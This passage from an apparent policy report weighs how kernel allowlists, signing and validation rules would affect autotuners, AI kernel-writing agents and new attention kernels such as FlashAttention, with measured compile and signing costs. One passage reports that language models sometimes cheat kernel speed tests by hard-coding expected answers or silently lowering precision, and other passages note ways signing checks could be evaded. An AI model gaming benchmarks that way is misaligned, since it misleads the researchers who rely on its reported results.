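This survey probably understates how much tuning happens. A programmer who ran a search once and typed the winning settings into the source would count as not using autotuning. The survey also leaves out kernels that torch.compile generates and code that researchers never publish. The number of Triton kernels has also grown. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta engineers, counts more than 8,000 inside the company, more than its CUDA kernels. That total does not show how many go through a tuner.

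Better evidence that a few variants are enough comes from matrix multiplication. Hochgraf and Pai (2025), in *A Few Fit Most*, studied the matrix-multiplication kernel in CLBlast, an open-source library. The kernel has 16 adjustable settings, which allow over a million configurations on some chips. Compiling them all would have taken more than nine days on the researchers' hardware. They sampled between 1,207 and 1,343 variants on each of five GPUs and timed them on up to 64 combinations of matrix sizes. They then looked for a small set of variants that would do well across all the sizes, assuming that the program always picks the best member of the set. The slowdown of a set $K$ is the geometric mean (the average suited to ratios) of

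$$\frac{\min_{k \in K} t_k(d,i)}{t^*(d,i)}$$

over every GPU $d$ and matrix size $i$, where $t_k$ is the running time of variant $k$ and $t^*$ is the best time that any variant achieved.

Ten variants chosen separately for each GPU came within 1.1 times the best time on all five GPUs, and ten variants shared by all the GPUs came within 1.2 times on four of them. A single variant could be much slower. CLBlast's default kernel, which its developers had tuned for multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, reached less than 15% of the best speed for some other sizes on a phone GPU.

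Hochgraf and Pai also tested sets of variants on GPUs whose timings they hadn't used to choose the sets. When they chose 15 variants using timings from 71 devices in CLBlast's public database, the average slowdown on their own five GPUs was 1.33 times, compared with 1.09 times when they chose using timings from those five GPUs. An allowlist would have the same problem whenever a new chip came out before the list was updated.

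All five GPUs date from 2015 to 2019, and none is a data-centre chip of the kind used for large AI models. But Nvidia seems to have reached a similar answer for its own chips, since its cuBLAS library has 24 matrix-multiplication kernels that its engineers selected in advance. Matrix multiplication is unusually well studied, so even if 24 variants are plenty for it, a new form of attention might need far more.

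Programs that serve models to users have further reasons to avoid tuning during a run. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention kernel built for vLLM. Triton's tuner saves its result for an exact set of arguments, so tuning for a 32-token request does not help with a 33-token one. Even looking up a saved result adds tens of microseconds to each launch, which can cancel the gain for short requests. To save time, vLLM also records the sequence of kernel launches at startup and replays it for each batch of requests, so the program cannot choose another variant during a replay.

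The IBM researchers therefore tuned ahead of time with small test programs that imitated real requests, and reduced the results to a few if-else rules. The published rules choose between two values for each of two block sizes, so they need at most four combinations. These rules made the kernel up to 9.8 times faster for short prompts on an Nvidia H100. Together with other improvements, they brought it to between 98.6% and 105.9% of the speed of flash_attn's third version in a full test with Llama 3.1 8B. It became vLLM's default attention kernel for AMD GPUs. A server that ran it would need a few attention kernels on the allowlist, and users would notice no difference.

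*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 384 tasks, from single operations to whole models, for testing AI-written kernels. The operations in that set were enough to run 472 of the 499 model architectures in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library of published models. Only five architectures needed a genuinely new operation. Petrie and Aarne's assumption that a limited library of operations covers most AI work therefore looks sound for running published models. The result doesn't show whether the assumption holds for training, and a library of published models leaves out failed experiments.

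Nobody tunes for every possible input because it would take too many trials. In the same project, Oliaro and colleagues logged 12.4 million calls from 11 models. Removing duplicates left 87,700 distinct cases, each with its own combination of operation, table dimensions and number format. Timing 20 settings for each case would take about 1.75 million trials, so they tested only 582 cases.

These results describe kernels that are ready for release, after the search for them is finished. Hochgraf and Pai could name their best ten only because they had already compiled and timed more than a thousand on each chip. Under an allowlist, that work would still have to be done, either by whoever writes the list or on machines outside the rule.

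### Kernels that AI agents write

An autotuner varies the settings of a kernel that a person has written, while an AI agent can rewrite the kernel itself, for instance by fusing two operations or changing the order in which it reads memory. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test, *KernelBench*, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that measures whether language models can write kernels that are both correct and faster than PyTorch's own. They found that models did better when they could see the results of running their kernels and try again. Most later systems build on that loop, so they compile many candidates for each one they keep.

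*AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that edits a single file. After each edit, the system checks that the new kernel gives correct results, times it, and either keeps the change or reverts it. A round takes about 90 seconds, split equally between the correctness check, the timing and the agent's work. That makes 40 experiments an hour, or 300 to 400 in a ten-hour run, and one version of the file remains at the end. The agent's instructions include trying different block sizes and using Triton's autotuner, so a single experiment can compile several variants. *KernelArc* (2026), a paper on a similar system, reports speeds on an H100 of up to 5.29 times that of PyTorch's eager mode, which runs each operation separately without torch.compile.

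Meta's system, KernelEvolve, works on a larger scale. It runs a tree search from a starting kernel, and at each step a language model tries to improve a promising version. A candidate's score is its speedup over compiled PyTorch code, or zero if it fails to compile or gives wrong answers. For a one-dimensional convolution (an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence), Meta's engineers ran 300 steps. The winning kernel's tuning list had more than 20 configurations. If every step had tuned over a list of that length, the search would have compiled about 6,000 variants for one finished kernel. The true number was probably lower, because some candidates failed and early versions may have had shorter lists.

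On Meta's production input, the new kernel ran 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's ordinary convolution on an H100 and 1.62 times as fast as a well-known workaround. On much larger inputs that Meta had not tuned for, it ran at roughly half PyTorch's speed. Meta therefore selects kernels offline, deploys only the fastest, and uses the standard library wherever the new kernel is slower.

For simpler operations, the search is shorter and the gain smaller. *KernelEvolve* shows 50-step searches for six basic operations, four of which ended up faster than compiled PyTorch. Meta generated kernels for 160 such operations on three types of chip, which would make 24,000 candidates if every search took 50 steps. The gains across all of Meta's examples range from 1.25 to 17 times, but the 17-fold figure comes from Meta's own MTIA chip, where standard software is less mature. Part of the aim on MTIA is to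 have a working kernel at all, because one missing operation can prevent a whole model from running on a new chip.

Such searches take modest computing time by the standards of AI research. *KernelOPT* (2026) used about 1,100 GPU-hours on 270 problems, or about four hours each on average, though a single model took up to 66 hours. Its main baseline was PyTorch code that Inductor had already autotuned, so the agent's search was in addition to ordinary autotuning.

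It is less clear how much speed this searching gains. Average speedups can mislead because a few very large ones pull them up. In a comparison that *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports, one system had an average speedup of 10.2 over eager PyTorch but a geometric mean of only 2.6. The baseline also matters. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) concludes that AI-written kernels rarely beat automatic compilation on operations limited by arithmetic, although they can beat eager PyTorch on operations limited by memory traffic, where fusing operations helps. When Oliaro and colleagues put kernels from five agents into complete models, speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times overall, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six coding agents reached at most about 10% of the chip's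 theoretical limit on 30 operations taken from real workloads.

In *CAKE* (2026), an agent wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, a newer variant of attention, without seeing the official kernel's source code. The agent's kernel ran 2.05 times as fast as the official one on average across six input sizes on an Nvidia B200. The researchers checked that it worked while serving a complete model and submitted it to FlashInfer, an open-source library of kernels for serving. A second submission to FlashInfer cut another kernel's running time by 18–23%. Both speedups are over specialised kernels, so they are more convincing than speedups over eager PyTorch. Agents are improving quickly, so results from even mid-2026 may understate what they can do now.

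A laboratory that lost a 1.25-fold gain across a whole model on all its jobs ($s = 1.25$ in the formula for extra GPU time) would need 25% more GPU time, well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might tolerate to satisfy regulations. But 1.25 was the best of the five agents' results and came from a test of running models, so it is better read as an upper limit for that test than as a typical loss.

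Some work on AI-written kernels already includes the kind of checking a reviewer would do. Language models sometimes cheat on speed tests, for example by storing the expected answers in the kernel or by quietly using less precise numbers. *CuTeGen* (2026) therefore included a manual reading of every generated kernel it evaluated and discarded speedups that came from lower precision. This is feasible for the finalists of a search but hardly for every candidate. Even one finalist can be a lot to read. The attention kernel that an agent wrote for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) runs to about 10,200 lines. Several of that agent's most important gains came from outside the kernel, such as removing a slow copy on the CPU, and a signing rule would not have affected those.

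### Which rules could cope with these numbers

An allowlist works well for finished software but badly for kernel searches, because a search consists of trying kernels that nobody has seen before. Storing the list would be easy, since the fingerprints of a million kernels take up only 32 megabytes. Agents and tuners could still work on machines that the rule doesn't cover, but those machines would need the same model of chip as the machines where the kernels will eventually run, because the best settings for one GPU can be poor on another.

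Human reviewers could not keep up with either kind of search if they had to approve every binary. At ten minutes per kernel, reviewing IBM's 450 variants would take 75 hours, and reviewing one night's work by the AutoKernel agent would take around 60. An automatic reviewer could handle the volume, but it would have to assess each binary in isolation, with no information about whether it was a serious candidate or a failed experiment.

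A signing rule could let unsigned kernels run briefly for testing and require a signature only for the one finally chosen. A time limit on each launch would restrict nothing, because a launch usually lasts a fraction of a second. A limit on each kernel's total running time would be easy to evade, because changing one byte gives the kernel a new fingerprint and restarts the count. The allowance would have to cover all the unsigned kernels on a group of chips together. IBM's 24-hour search spent about five hours running kernels, less than 1% of one GPU's time over a month. A nightly agent would need more, perhaps six or seven hours of testing a night. A laboratory with a thousand GPUs could easily fit that into a small allowance, but a student with one GPU could not.

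Delegated signing would be fast enough only if the laboratory's server signed kernels automatically, because a colleague who had to review each variant would be no faster than an outside reviewer.

Trusted-compiler signing can handle thousands of variants a day with no extra decisions, since the compiler works the same way whether a person, a tuner or an agent chose the settings. It is weaker where the compiler keeps changing. Meta automatically rebuilds the software environment in which KernelEvolve tests kernels, typically every day, including updates to the Triton compiler. An authority would have to approve new compiler builds at that pace or leave Meta's agents working with old ones. Some searches also bypass the compiler. On Meta's own chips, the agent can edit the C++ code that Triton produces and test it without rerunning the full compilation. A rule for GPUs would have to forbid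 any similar shortcut or bring it under the signing system.

The number of kernels causes the least difficulty under a record-only rule. The laboratory could delete the binaries that the search rejected, as long as it could recreate them. It would also have to log which variant won, because a repeated search can pick a different one. Inspectors who sampled by GPU time would rarely select rejected variants, which use very little of it.

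These forms could be compared if somebody counted the distinct kernel binaries that a research group loads in a month and measured the GPU time each one uses. The driver could collect both by fingerprinting each kernel when a program loads it, and it would be useful to compare a university cluster with an industrial laboratory. The count would show whether human approval is conceivable, but the GPU time could matter even more. If kernels that run for less than an hour in total make up nearly all the binaries but only 1 or 2% of the computing, a regulator could let them run unsigned within a fixed allowance and concentrate on the few used in long training runs.

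## How long compiling and signing would take

Autotuners and AI agents can try hundreds of kernels in a night only because each attempt is short. A signing rule would lengthen every attempt that produces a new binary. After each edit, the source would have to be compiled, a signature requested, any review by the signer completed, and the signature verified when the chip loads the kernel. Researchers already wait for compiling, so the signing latency is the time taken by the other three steps. Computing and verifying a signature takes milliseconds, but a review could take days.

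### Compiling

A kernel's compile time depends mostly on the tool. *AutoKernel* gives one to five seconds for Triton. Hochgraf and Pai measured median compile times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for CLBlast's matrix-multiplication kernel on five GPUs, with binaries that averaged 7 to 22 kilobytes. On their Nvidia card, compiling a variant took as long as running it almost 900 times. That delay hardly matters for a kernel that a training run launches millions of times, but it matters a great deal to a tuner, which may discard the variant after a few trial runs. This helps explain why compilation took up most of IBM's tuning time.

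CUDA C++ can be much slower to compile. Many of the fastest attention kernels for Nvidia chips rely on C++ templates, which make the compiler generate a specialised version of the code for each combination of settings. The attention kernel in the third version of flash_attn takes about 55 seconds to compile, and the kernel that computes gradients during training takes 45. Users of that version typically need hundreds of kernels compiled in advance. The fourth version uses CuTe DSL, a newer Nvidia tool for writing equally detailed kernels in Python, and its two kernels compile in 2.5 and 1.4 seconds.

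Nvidia claims similarly large gains. According to its *Achieve CUTLASS C++ Performance with Python APIs Using CuTe DSL*, matrix-multiplication kernels for its Blackwell chips compile about 100 times faster than their C++ equivalents, and attention kernels 30 to 50 times faster, while running at nearly the same speed. Both sets of figures come from people promoting the tool, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the figures were considerably exaggerated. Nvidia expects developers to use the saved time to try more block sizes and memory layouts, which would mean more binaries to sign.

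Compiling 450 variants one after another would take almost seven hours at 55 seconds each, or 19 minutes at 2.5 seconds each. A fixed signing delay would therefore slow the newest tools most in proportion. If every signature took a minute, the wait for a C++ template kernel would roughly double, while the wait for a CuTe DSL kernel would be 25 times as long.

Triton can be slow to compile some kernels. *zkDuel* (2026) compares Triton and CUDA on kernels for cryptographic proofs, one of which reads 22 input tables. Triton compiled that kernel in seconds for 32-bit numbers, minutes for 64-bit and 128-bit numbers, and hours for 256-bit numbers. At 64 and 128 bits, one compiler step that analyses memory reads and writes took 96–99% of the time. CUDA still compiled the largest version. The kernel was unusually big because its loops were fully unrolled (written out as one long run of instructions),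 which is rare in AI kernels. But a researcher who hit the same limit would want to switch to CUDA, and a rule that approved only Triton's compiler would prevent that.

With torch.compile, researchers wait for a whole model to compile. PyTorch's *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero* reports that Inductor, which generates, tunes and compiles the kernels, took about half of compilation time in most of its training benchmarks. Capturing the Python code and preparing the gradient computation took the rest. It estimates that saving the results of the two slowest stages could cut the time for a repeat run by 90% or more. Engineers working with Meta describe a similar effort on PyTorch's website, partly aimed at shortening the list of configurations that the Triton tuner tries. Under a signing rule, each configuration they removed would also mean one fewer signature.

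Reusing saved kernels would reduce the number of signing requests. Triton's cache already lets most repeat runs skip compiling, and later stages of torch.compile can reuse the cached binary too, as *Trident* (2026) explains. If the signature were stored with the binary, one request would cover every later run. Triton's tuner loses its timings when a program restarts, but the binaries stay on disk, so the tuner would have to time the kernels again but not request new signatures.

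### Requesting a signature

To sign a 20-kilobyte kernel, a server computes the kernel's fingerprint, which takes well under a millisecond, and then applies a private key to it. Applying the key takes around a millisecond on one processor core with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and less with newer elliptic-curve keys. Verifying an RSA signature takes a few hundredths of a millisecond. These are rough speeds for current servers, and OpenSSL, a cryptography library, includes a test that measures them on any machine. At a millisecond per signature, a single core could sign IBM's 450 variants in about half a second.

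The rest of a request consists of proving who is asking, sending data over a network and keeping records. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) shows what this involves with ordinary tools. It introduces Model Cache Vault, a program that packs a whole cache of compiled kernels into a container image, a standard package for moving software between machines. The developer then signs the image with Cosign, a tool from the open-source Sigstore project:

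1. Cosign creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. It opens a web page where the developer logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account.
3. Sigstore's service issues a certificate for the signature.
4. Cosign adds an entry to a public log from which nobody can remove it.
5. It stores the signature in the online registry that holds the image.

Red Hat does not time these steps. Only the login needs a person, and it probably takes less than a minute. An automated system could identify itself without a browser, and then the request should take a few seconds. The surrounding work probably also takes seconds. Timestamps in Red Hat's sample output show that packing a one-kernel cache took about a second, and fetching one and checking that it suited the machine's GPU took about two.

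Whoever designs a compulsory scheme would have to decide whether to copy the public log. Some companies would object because it would show outsiders when and how often a laboratory was signing kernels, though not what the kernels did. A log open only to inspectors would provide much of what a record-only rule requires.

Finished software can be signed when its kernels are compiled in advance, a step that already saves time. Red Hat started a vLLM server for Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with two AMD GPUs in 112 seconds when vLLM had to compile its kernels, and in 62 seconds when it loaded them from a prepared image. Lee, a Red Hat engineer, reports in a talk summary that signed kernel caches cut the time before a new vLLM server was ready by 30–70%, depending on the model and the GPU. An unsigned cache would save at least as much, because the savings come from skipping compilation. Still, a company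 that starts hundreds of identical servers would hardly notice the time signing adds.

One signature covers the entire image, however many kernels it contains. This is less useful in a search over kernel variants, because each new round needs a new image. Red Hat also chose this approach partly because a server with no suitable image can still start, though slowly, by compiling its own kernels. Under an allowlist or per-binary approval, that server would not start until someone had approved kernels for its hardware.

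### Red Hat's signed cache for Triton

A week after it described the signed images, Red Hat published its procedure for signing individual Triton kernels. The user runs a program at small scale and tests the kernels. A script then copies them, corrects the file locations in Triton's index and signs the files with the user's RSA private key. Triton lets outside code replace the module in its cache system that locates compiled files, and Red Hat's plug-in replaces that module. A settings file lists the signed directory and the matching public key.

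On the next run, the plug-in checks the signatures as it reads the index, and an invalid signature usually ends the program. Red Hat suggests this for long computations in which machines join and leave, where a corrupted file could otherwise go unnoticed.

Both keys belong to the user, so a valid signature shows that the user once approved the kernel, and the user can sign other kernels too. To turn this into a regulator's scheme, someone would have to put the regulator's public key in the settings file and prevent the user from editing the file.

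The plug-in can't sign during JIT compilation because of the file locations in that index, not because of cryptography. Triton's developers could record locations relative to the index, or a signer could sign only the binary. Either change should allow signing at the end of each compilation, adding about a millisecond to the one to five seconds Triton already takes.

The order of the steps is a bigger obstacle to a compulsory rule. Red Hat's users run their kernels first and sign the ones that work. A rule that required a signature before the first run would forbid the small run and the tests, or move them to exempt chips. Compiling ahead of time could replace the small run, but nothing can replace the tests. The laboratory would have to sign untested kernels, including those with bugs.

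The plug-in's check also has gaps that matter little for catching corrupted files but a lot for stopping a determined user. The plug-in gives Triton a list of file locations, and separate driver code, which Triton generates on the user's machine, then opens the files. Somebody could in principle change a kernel after it is checked and before it is loaded. Red Hat's procedure also leaves Triton's driver code unsigned. A check in Nvidia's or AMD's driver would also cover the PyTorch and vLLM caches, which bypass the plug-in, because every kernel has to pass through that driver.

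### Why the number of rounds matters

A researcher who needs one signature waits once. A search waits every time it has to see results before choosing what to compile next. Suppose that a search tests $V$ variants in $R$ successive rounds, that each round's request takes a time $L$ however many kernels it contains, that the signer then needs machine time $m$ for each signature, and that $p$ signers work in parallel. The rule adds

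$$T = R \times L + \frac{V \times m}{p}$$

to the search. The second term is negligible for automatic signing, at half a second for 450 variants and one signer. It stops being negligible if $m$ is the time a human reviewer spends on each kernel. Adding reviewers then helps only up to the number of variants in a round, because the next round's variants do not exist yet.

The first term depends on how the search groups its variants into rounds. IBM's tuner evaluated 450 variants for one attention workload. If a search tested that many in 45 successive rounds of ten, signing would add 45 seconds at a latency of one second per round, 3 hours 45 minutes at five minutes, and 45 days at one day. If the search could send all 450 in one batch, it would wait only once. The table also includes a latency of one hour, a guess at how long a busy colleague might take under delegated signing, and a night's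 work by the *AutoKernel* agent, counted as 400 rounds.

| Signing latency | 450 variants in 45 rounds | 450 variants in one batch | 400 rounds by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 45 seconds | 1 second | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 45 hours | 1 hour | almost 17 days |
| 1 day | 45 days | 1 day | 400 days |

IBM's search could probably have used the single batch, because Triton's built-in tuner works through a fixed list. A modified tuner could compile every variant on the list, send them all for signing, and start timing them when the signatures came back. The 45 rounds represent an adaptive search, which chooses the next ten variants based on how fast the last ten ran, so it can't send them all for signing at once.

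Adaptive search is meant to avoid compiling every variant, which is why Ringlein and colleagues call for smarter search methods. A long signing latency would instead push researchers towards compiling the whole list at once and trying every variant. That is practical for a short list. The 288 variants in the earlier example would take at most 24 minutes to compile at five seconds each, and once they were signed, an adaptive search could choose freely among them. It is impractical for CLBlast's matrix-multiplication kernel, which has about a million configurations.

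An AI agent that rewrites the code can't list its kernels in advance, because each version depends on which earlier ones succeeded. *AutoKernel* starts each edit from the best kernel so far, shows the agent a history of earlier attempts, and keeps the new version only if it is more than 1% faster. The agent usually takes 90 seconds a round, so it completes 400 rounds in a ten-hour night. Adding one second of latency to each round would reduce that by about four rounds. Adding five minutes would leave 92 rounds, and adding an hour would leave nine.

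Agents could adapt to some extent. An agent facing a five-minute wait might write eight different edits per request and keep the best, but it couldn't learn from the first edit before writing the second. It could also work on several kernels in turn to keep the GPU busy while signatures were pending, though the search for each kernel would still take as long as the formula predicts. People can do the same, and most researchers already have something else to do while a job runs. Switching between tasks takes time and attention that the formula leaves out.

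Delays are worst in the middle of a large job. If torch.compile encounters tensors of a new size during training, it may need to compile another kernel, and the GPUs sit idle until that kernel is compiled and signed. A five-minute delay on 1,000 GPUs wastes 83 GPU-hours. A team could avoid this by running through every size beforehand and requesting the signatures then, but that is difficult for exploratory runs, where the sizes are harder to predict.

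### Checking the binary automatically

Another way to shorten the wait is to do without a signer and let a program inspect each kernel as it loads. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built such a validator for AMD GPUs. They wanted programs whose owners distrust one another to share a chip safely. Honeycomb reads the kernel's machine code directly, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it, and a patched or home-made compiler is as acceptable as an official one. It refuses to launch a kernel unless it can establish that:

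- the kernel never reads a register (a small store of working data on the chip) that it has not first filled, since the old contents might belong to another program;
- every memory access stays within the regions that the kernel has permission to use;
- the kernel starts at its proper entry point and every jump in the code leads to a valid instruction, so that execution cannot stray into code that the validator never examined.

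Most of the work goes into the memory check. One of the paper's examples is a kernel that fills a list with a single value, using 128 groups of 256 threads. Thread $l$ of group $g$ writes four bytes at the address

$$\text{start} + 4\,(256\,g + l).$$

Since $g$ is at most 127 and $l$ at most 255, the last write begins 131,068 bytes after the start. The validator therefore only needs a guarantee that the list begins at least 131,072 bytes before the end of the permitted region. The developer states such limits as "preconditions", and Honeycomb checks them against the kernel's arguments at every launch. The method fails when an address depends on data the kernel reads while running, as in a table lookup whose position comes from another table. The developer must then add a check inside the kernel.

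None of the 149 kernels, which came from 23 programs, took more than about 30 milliseconds to validate, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instructions. The slowest program to validate was NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, whose 73 kernels took 162 milliseconds in total. Validation happens once, when the program loads. In the formula, $L$ is therefore close to zero and $m$ is at most about 30 milliseconds, so 450 variants would add at most about 13.5 seconds on one processor core. IBM's larger Triton binaries might take longer.

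The language models lost little speed under Honeycomb, mainly because they spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which accesses memory in a regular pattern. BERT, a model for analysing text, ran 2% slower and NanoGPT ran at its normal speed. Across all the programs, the results ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. The slowest was an image-processing program, slowed mostly by a simplified driver that handled large memory copies slowly. Honeycomb also checks at each launch that the kernel is one it has validated, which takes about 8 microseconds. For a model that launches 3,200 kernels a second, as in the earlier estimate of log sizes, these checks would take 26 milliseconds of every second, though some of that time would overlap with kernels that are still running. A signing rule might need a similar check, unless the chip could protect each kernel from changes after verifying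 it.

Developers had to do a modest amount of extra work. Mai and colleagues didn't need to add checks inside BERT's kernels. NanoGPT needed 44, which they put in its sorting kernels, and sorting took less than 0.02% of the running time. NanoGPT also needed 1,529 preconditions, but a script wrote many of the tedious ones. Getting PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder, so the team modified the software underneath PyTorch instead.

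Kernel searches would be harder for the validator to handle. It sometimes failed to follow heavily optimised code, and in at least one case Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source to undo the compiler's optimisation. Autotuners and agents look for this kind of unusual, fast machine code. A rejection would arrive within milliseconds, though, so an agent could treat it like any other failed test and try again. The prototype covers only one model of consumer graphics card, and one of its planned layers of protection was not yet active during the tests, so a complete system could be slower. Nvidia does not publish a full description of its chips' machine code, so an outside team would find it harder to build the same thing for the GPUs that most AI researchers use.

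Honeycomb's three checks cover a kernel's safety but not its purpose. Validation could therefore replace signatures where the aim is to stop a kernel from reading or overwriting another program's data. It would help less with the wider worry behind the SL5 standard, that kernels might leak a model's parameters, because Mai and colleagues exclude attacks that pass information through timing or power use. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of training, a regulator would need a validator that recognised training, and reading kernels one at a time is a poor way to do that.

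### A trial that would settle the question

The formula gives the waiting time for a search that doesn't adapt to the delay. A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much researchers would lose after adjusting. It needs no real signatures, because only the wait matters. A small program could intercept each binary as the driver loads it, compute its fingerprint, and hold any new binary for a set time.

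AI agents are the easiest subjects because researchers can run many copies under identical conditions. They could give an agent like *AutoKernel* the same set of kernels to improve and randomly assign each run a delay of zero, one second, 30 seconds or five minutes. Thirty ten-hour runs at each setting would take 1,200 GPU-hours, close to what *KernelOPT* used for its experiments. They would then compare the speed of the best correct kernel from each run. In half the runs, they should tell the agent about the delay and let it send several candidates at once, since the gain from batching is the main thing the formula cannot predict.

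A trial with people would need a different design. A dozen or more kernel developers and model researchers could work on their own projects with the delay switched on in randomly chosen weeks. The experimenters would record finished experiments, idle GPU time and ideas that people dropped because testing them had become tedious. With so few participants, the trial would detect only large effects. Few people would volunteer for a one-day delay, but the experimenters could use records of when kernels were loaded in the undelayed weeks to count the successive rounds in a typical project. Multiplying that count by one day would give an upper estimate of the added time.

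If agents did as well with a one-second delay as with none, automatic signing by a laboratory's server or a trusted compiler would barely slow research. If they did much worse with a five-minute delay, even with batching, that would be a strong argument against any rule that puts a person or a slow outside service between compiling and running. Only a small drop in performance at five minutes would most help supporters of outside review, because it would mean that searches need far fewer successive rounds than their designers now use.

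## New kernels written and released by researchers

Autotuners and AI agents mostly produce variants of existing kernels. Researchers also design new ones, usually because the operation they want to study would otherwise be too slow or need too much memory. New kernels are much rarer than variants, but other people adopt the good ones and may use them for years, so a rule that delayed or blocked one would affect many people besides its author. Attention is the best-documented case, because researchers have rewritten its kernel for each recent generation of Nvidia GPUs.

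### What a fused attention kernel saves

A fused attention kernel is faster mainly because it keeps the large table of scores out of the GPU's main memory. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared their fused kernel with plain attention on an Nvidia A100, using the attention computation from GPT-2 medium, an early language model, with 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The test covered the forward pass, which produces the output, and the backward pass, which computes how training should adjust the model.

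| | Plain attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The fused kernel did 13% more arithmetic than the plain method but finished in less than a fifth of the time. The A100's main memory delivers 1.5–2 terabytes a second and its on-chip memory about 19, but the on-chip memory holds only about 20 megabytes in total. One table of scores for this batch has about a billion entries, or 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the plain method has to keep it in main memory.

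The extra arithmetic comes from the backward pass, which needs the weights a second time. The plain method saves them during the forward pass. FlashAttention throws them away and recomputes them on the chip, block by block, from the queries, the keys and a few saved totals. For a text of $N$ tokens, the traffic to main memory grows as

$$Nd + N^2 \ \text{(plain)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N^2 d^2}{M} \ \text{(fused)},$$

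where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $M$ is how many numbers fit in the on-chip memory of one of the GPU's processors. Here $d$ is 64 and $M$ is roughly 50,000, so the formulas, which leave out constant factors, predict about a twelfth of the traffic. The measured figure was about a ninth.

Compilers can automatically fuse operations that treat each number separately, but each attention weight depends on a whole row of scores. Dao and colleagues also noted that the common Python libraries didn't give programmers fine control over memory, so they wrote their kernel in CUDA.

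The gap was still large three years later. In their autotuning study, Ringlein and colleagues timed a 29-line PyTorch version of attention on texts of 1,024 tokens and found it 6 to 13 times slower than the specialised libraries on the two GPUs they tested. These figures are for the attention layer alone. The earlier formula for extra GPU time, $f\,(s-1)$, gives the effect on a whole model if $f$ is attention's share of the running time. With an illustrative share of 20%, a sixfold slowdown in attention would double the model's running time, and a thirteenfold slowdown would make it 3.4 times as long. Dao and colleagues' GPT-2 result is in a similar range. They trained the model three times as fast as two widely used programs, though their gain over a record-setting BERT run with shorter texts was only 15%.

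Some experiments were impossible without the new kernel. In the Path-X test, a model reads an image pixel by pixel, as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, and decides whether a dashed line connects two points. No Transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) had done better than chance on it. With FlashAttention, one reached 61.4% accuracy simply because it could now handle a sequence that long. Adding up GPU-hours would miss this kind of loss, because experiments that can't be run use no GPU time.

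A researcher who uses ordinary attention would lose none of this under an allowlist today, because PyTorch now includes FlashAttention and the list would surely contain it. The loss would fall on someone who changes attention in a way that no listed kernel supports, though she may not have to write a kernel herself. Ringlein and colleagues describe FlexAttention, which combines an optimised attention implementation with a scoring rule that the user supplies, such as the distance penalty $\lambda\,|i-j|$. FlexAttention still has to compile a new kernel for that rule, so the researcher would get her result quickly under trusted-compiler signing but could not run the kernel under an allowlist.

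### FlashAttention from 2022 to 2026

Each version of FlashAttention was a response to a problem that the previous one had left or that a new chip had created.

| Version | Published | Main target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid-2022 | A100 (Ampere generation) | Up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's attention on GPT-2 |
| 2 | 2023 | A100 | Up to 70% of the chip's theoretical peak |
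| 3 | July 2024 | H100 (Hopper generation) | 1.5–2 times as fast as version 2; up to 75% of peak |
| 4 | Code in mid-2025, paper in March 2026 | B200 (Blackwell generation) | Up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13; up to 71% of peak |

FlashAttention-2 used the A100 well but reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) redesigned the kernel for the H100. The newer chip has its own instruction for matrix multiplication, and code that used the older one could reach only about two thirds of the peak. According to the accompanying blog post, rewriting the kernel around the new hardware features raised its speed from about 350 trillion to between 540 and 570 trillion operations a second.

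Better scheduling produced most of the remaining gain. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and an H100 can do about 256 times as many matrix-multiplication operations per second as exponentials. With vectors of length 128, attention needs 512 times as many matrix-multiplication operations as exponentials, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. In version 3, two groups of threads take turns, so that one computes exponentials while the chip multiplies matrices for the other. This and further overlapping within each group raised the speed to between 640 and 660 trillion operations a second in the same test.

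Ringlein and colleagues say adapting the library to Hopper took over a year. Users didn't have to run their H100s at a third of peak that whole time, because cuDNN, Nvidia's closed library of neural-network kernels, and the open-source library ThunderKittens already used the new instructions. If a new design takes a year to write, a two-week wait for a signature adds about 4%.

The move to Blackwell was harder because Hopper's matrix-multiplication instructions don't work on Blackwell chips (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026, *FlashAttention-4*). An allowlisted copy of version 3's main kernel would therefore not have run on Blackwell, and somebody would have had to write, test and submit a new one before anyone could use the chips at full speed.

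Blackwell also doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the speed of exponentials unchanged. For a block of $M$ queries and $N$ keys, each of the B200's 148 processors needs

$$\frac{4MNd}{8192} \ \text{cycles to multiply matrices} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{MN}{16} \ \text{cycles for exponentials.}$$

With $M$, $N$ and $d$ all equal to 128, both take 1,024 cycles. Zadouri and colleagues therefore moved some of the exponentials, between 10% and 25% of them, to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. They split each one into two factors,

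$$2^x = 2^{\lfloor x \rfloor} \times 2^{\,x - \lfloor x \rfloor}.$$

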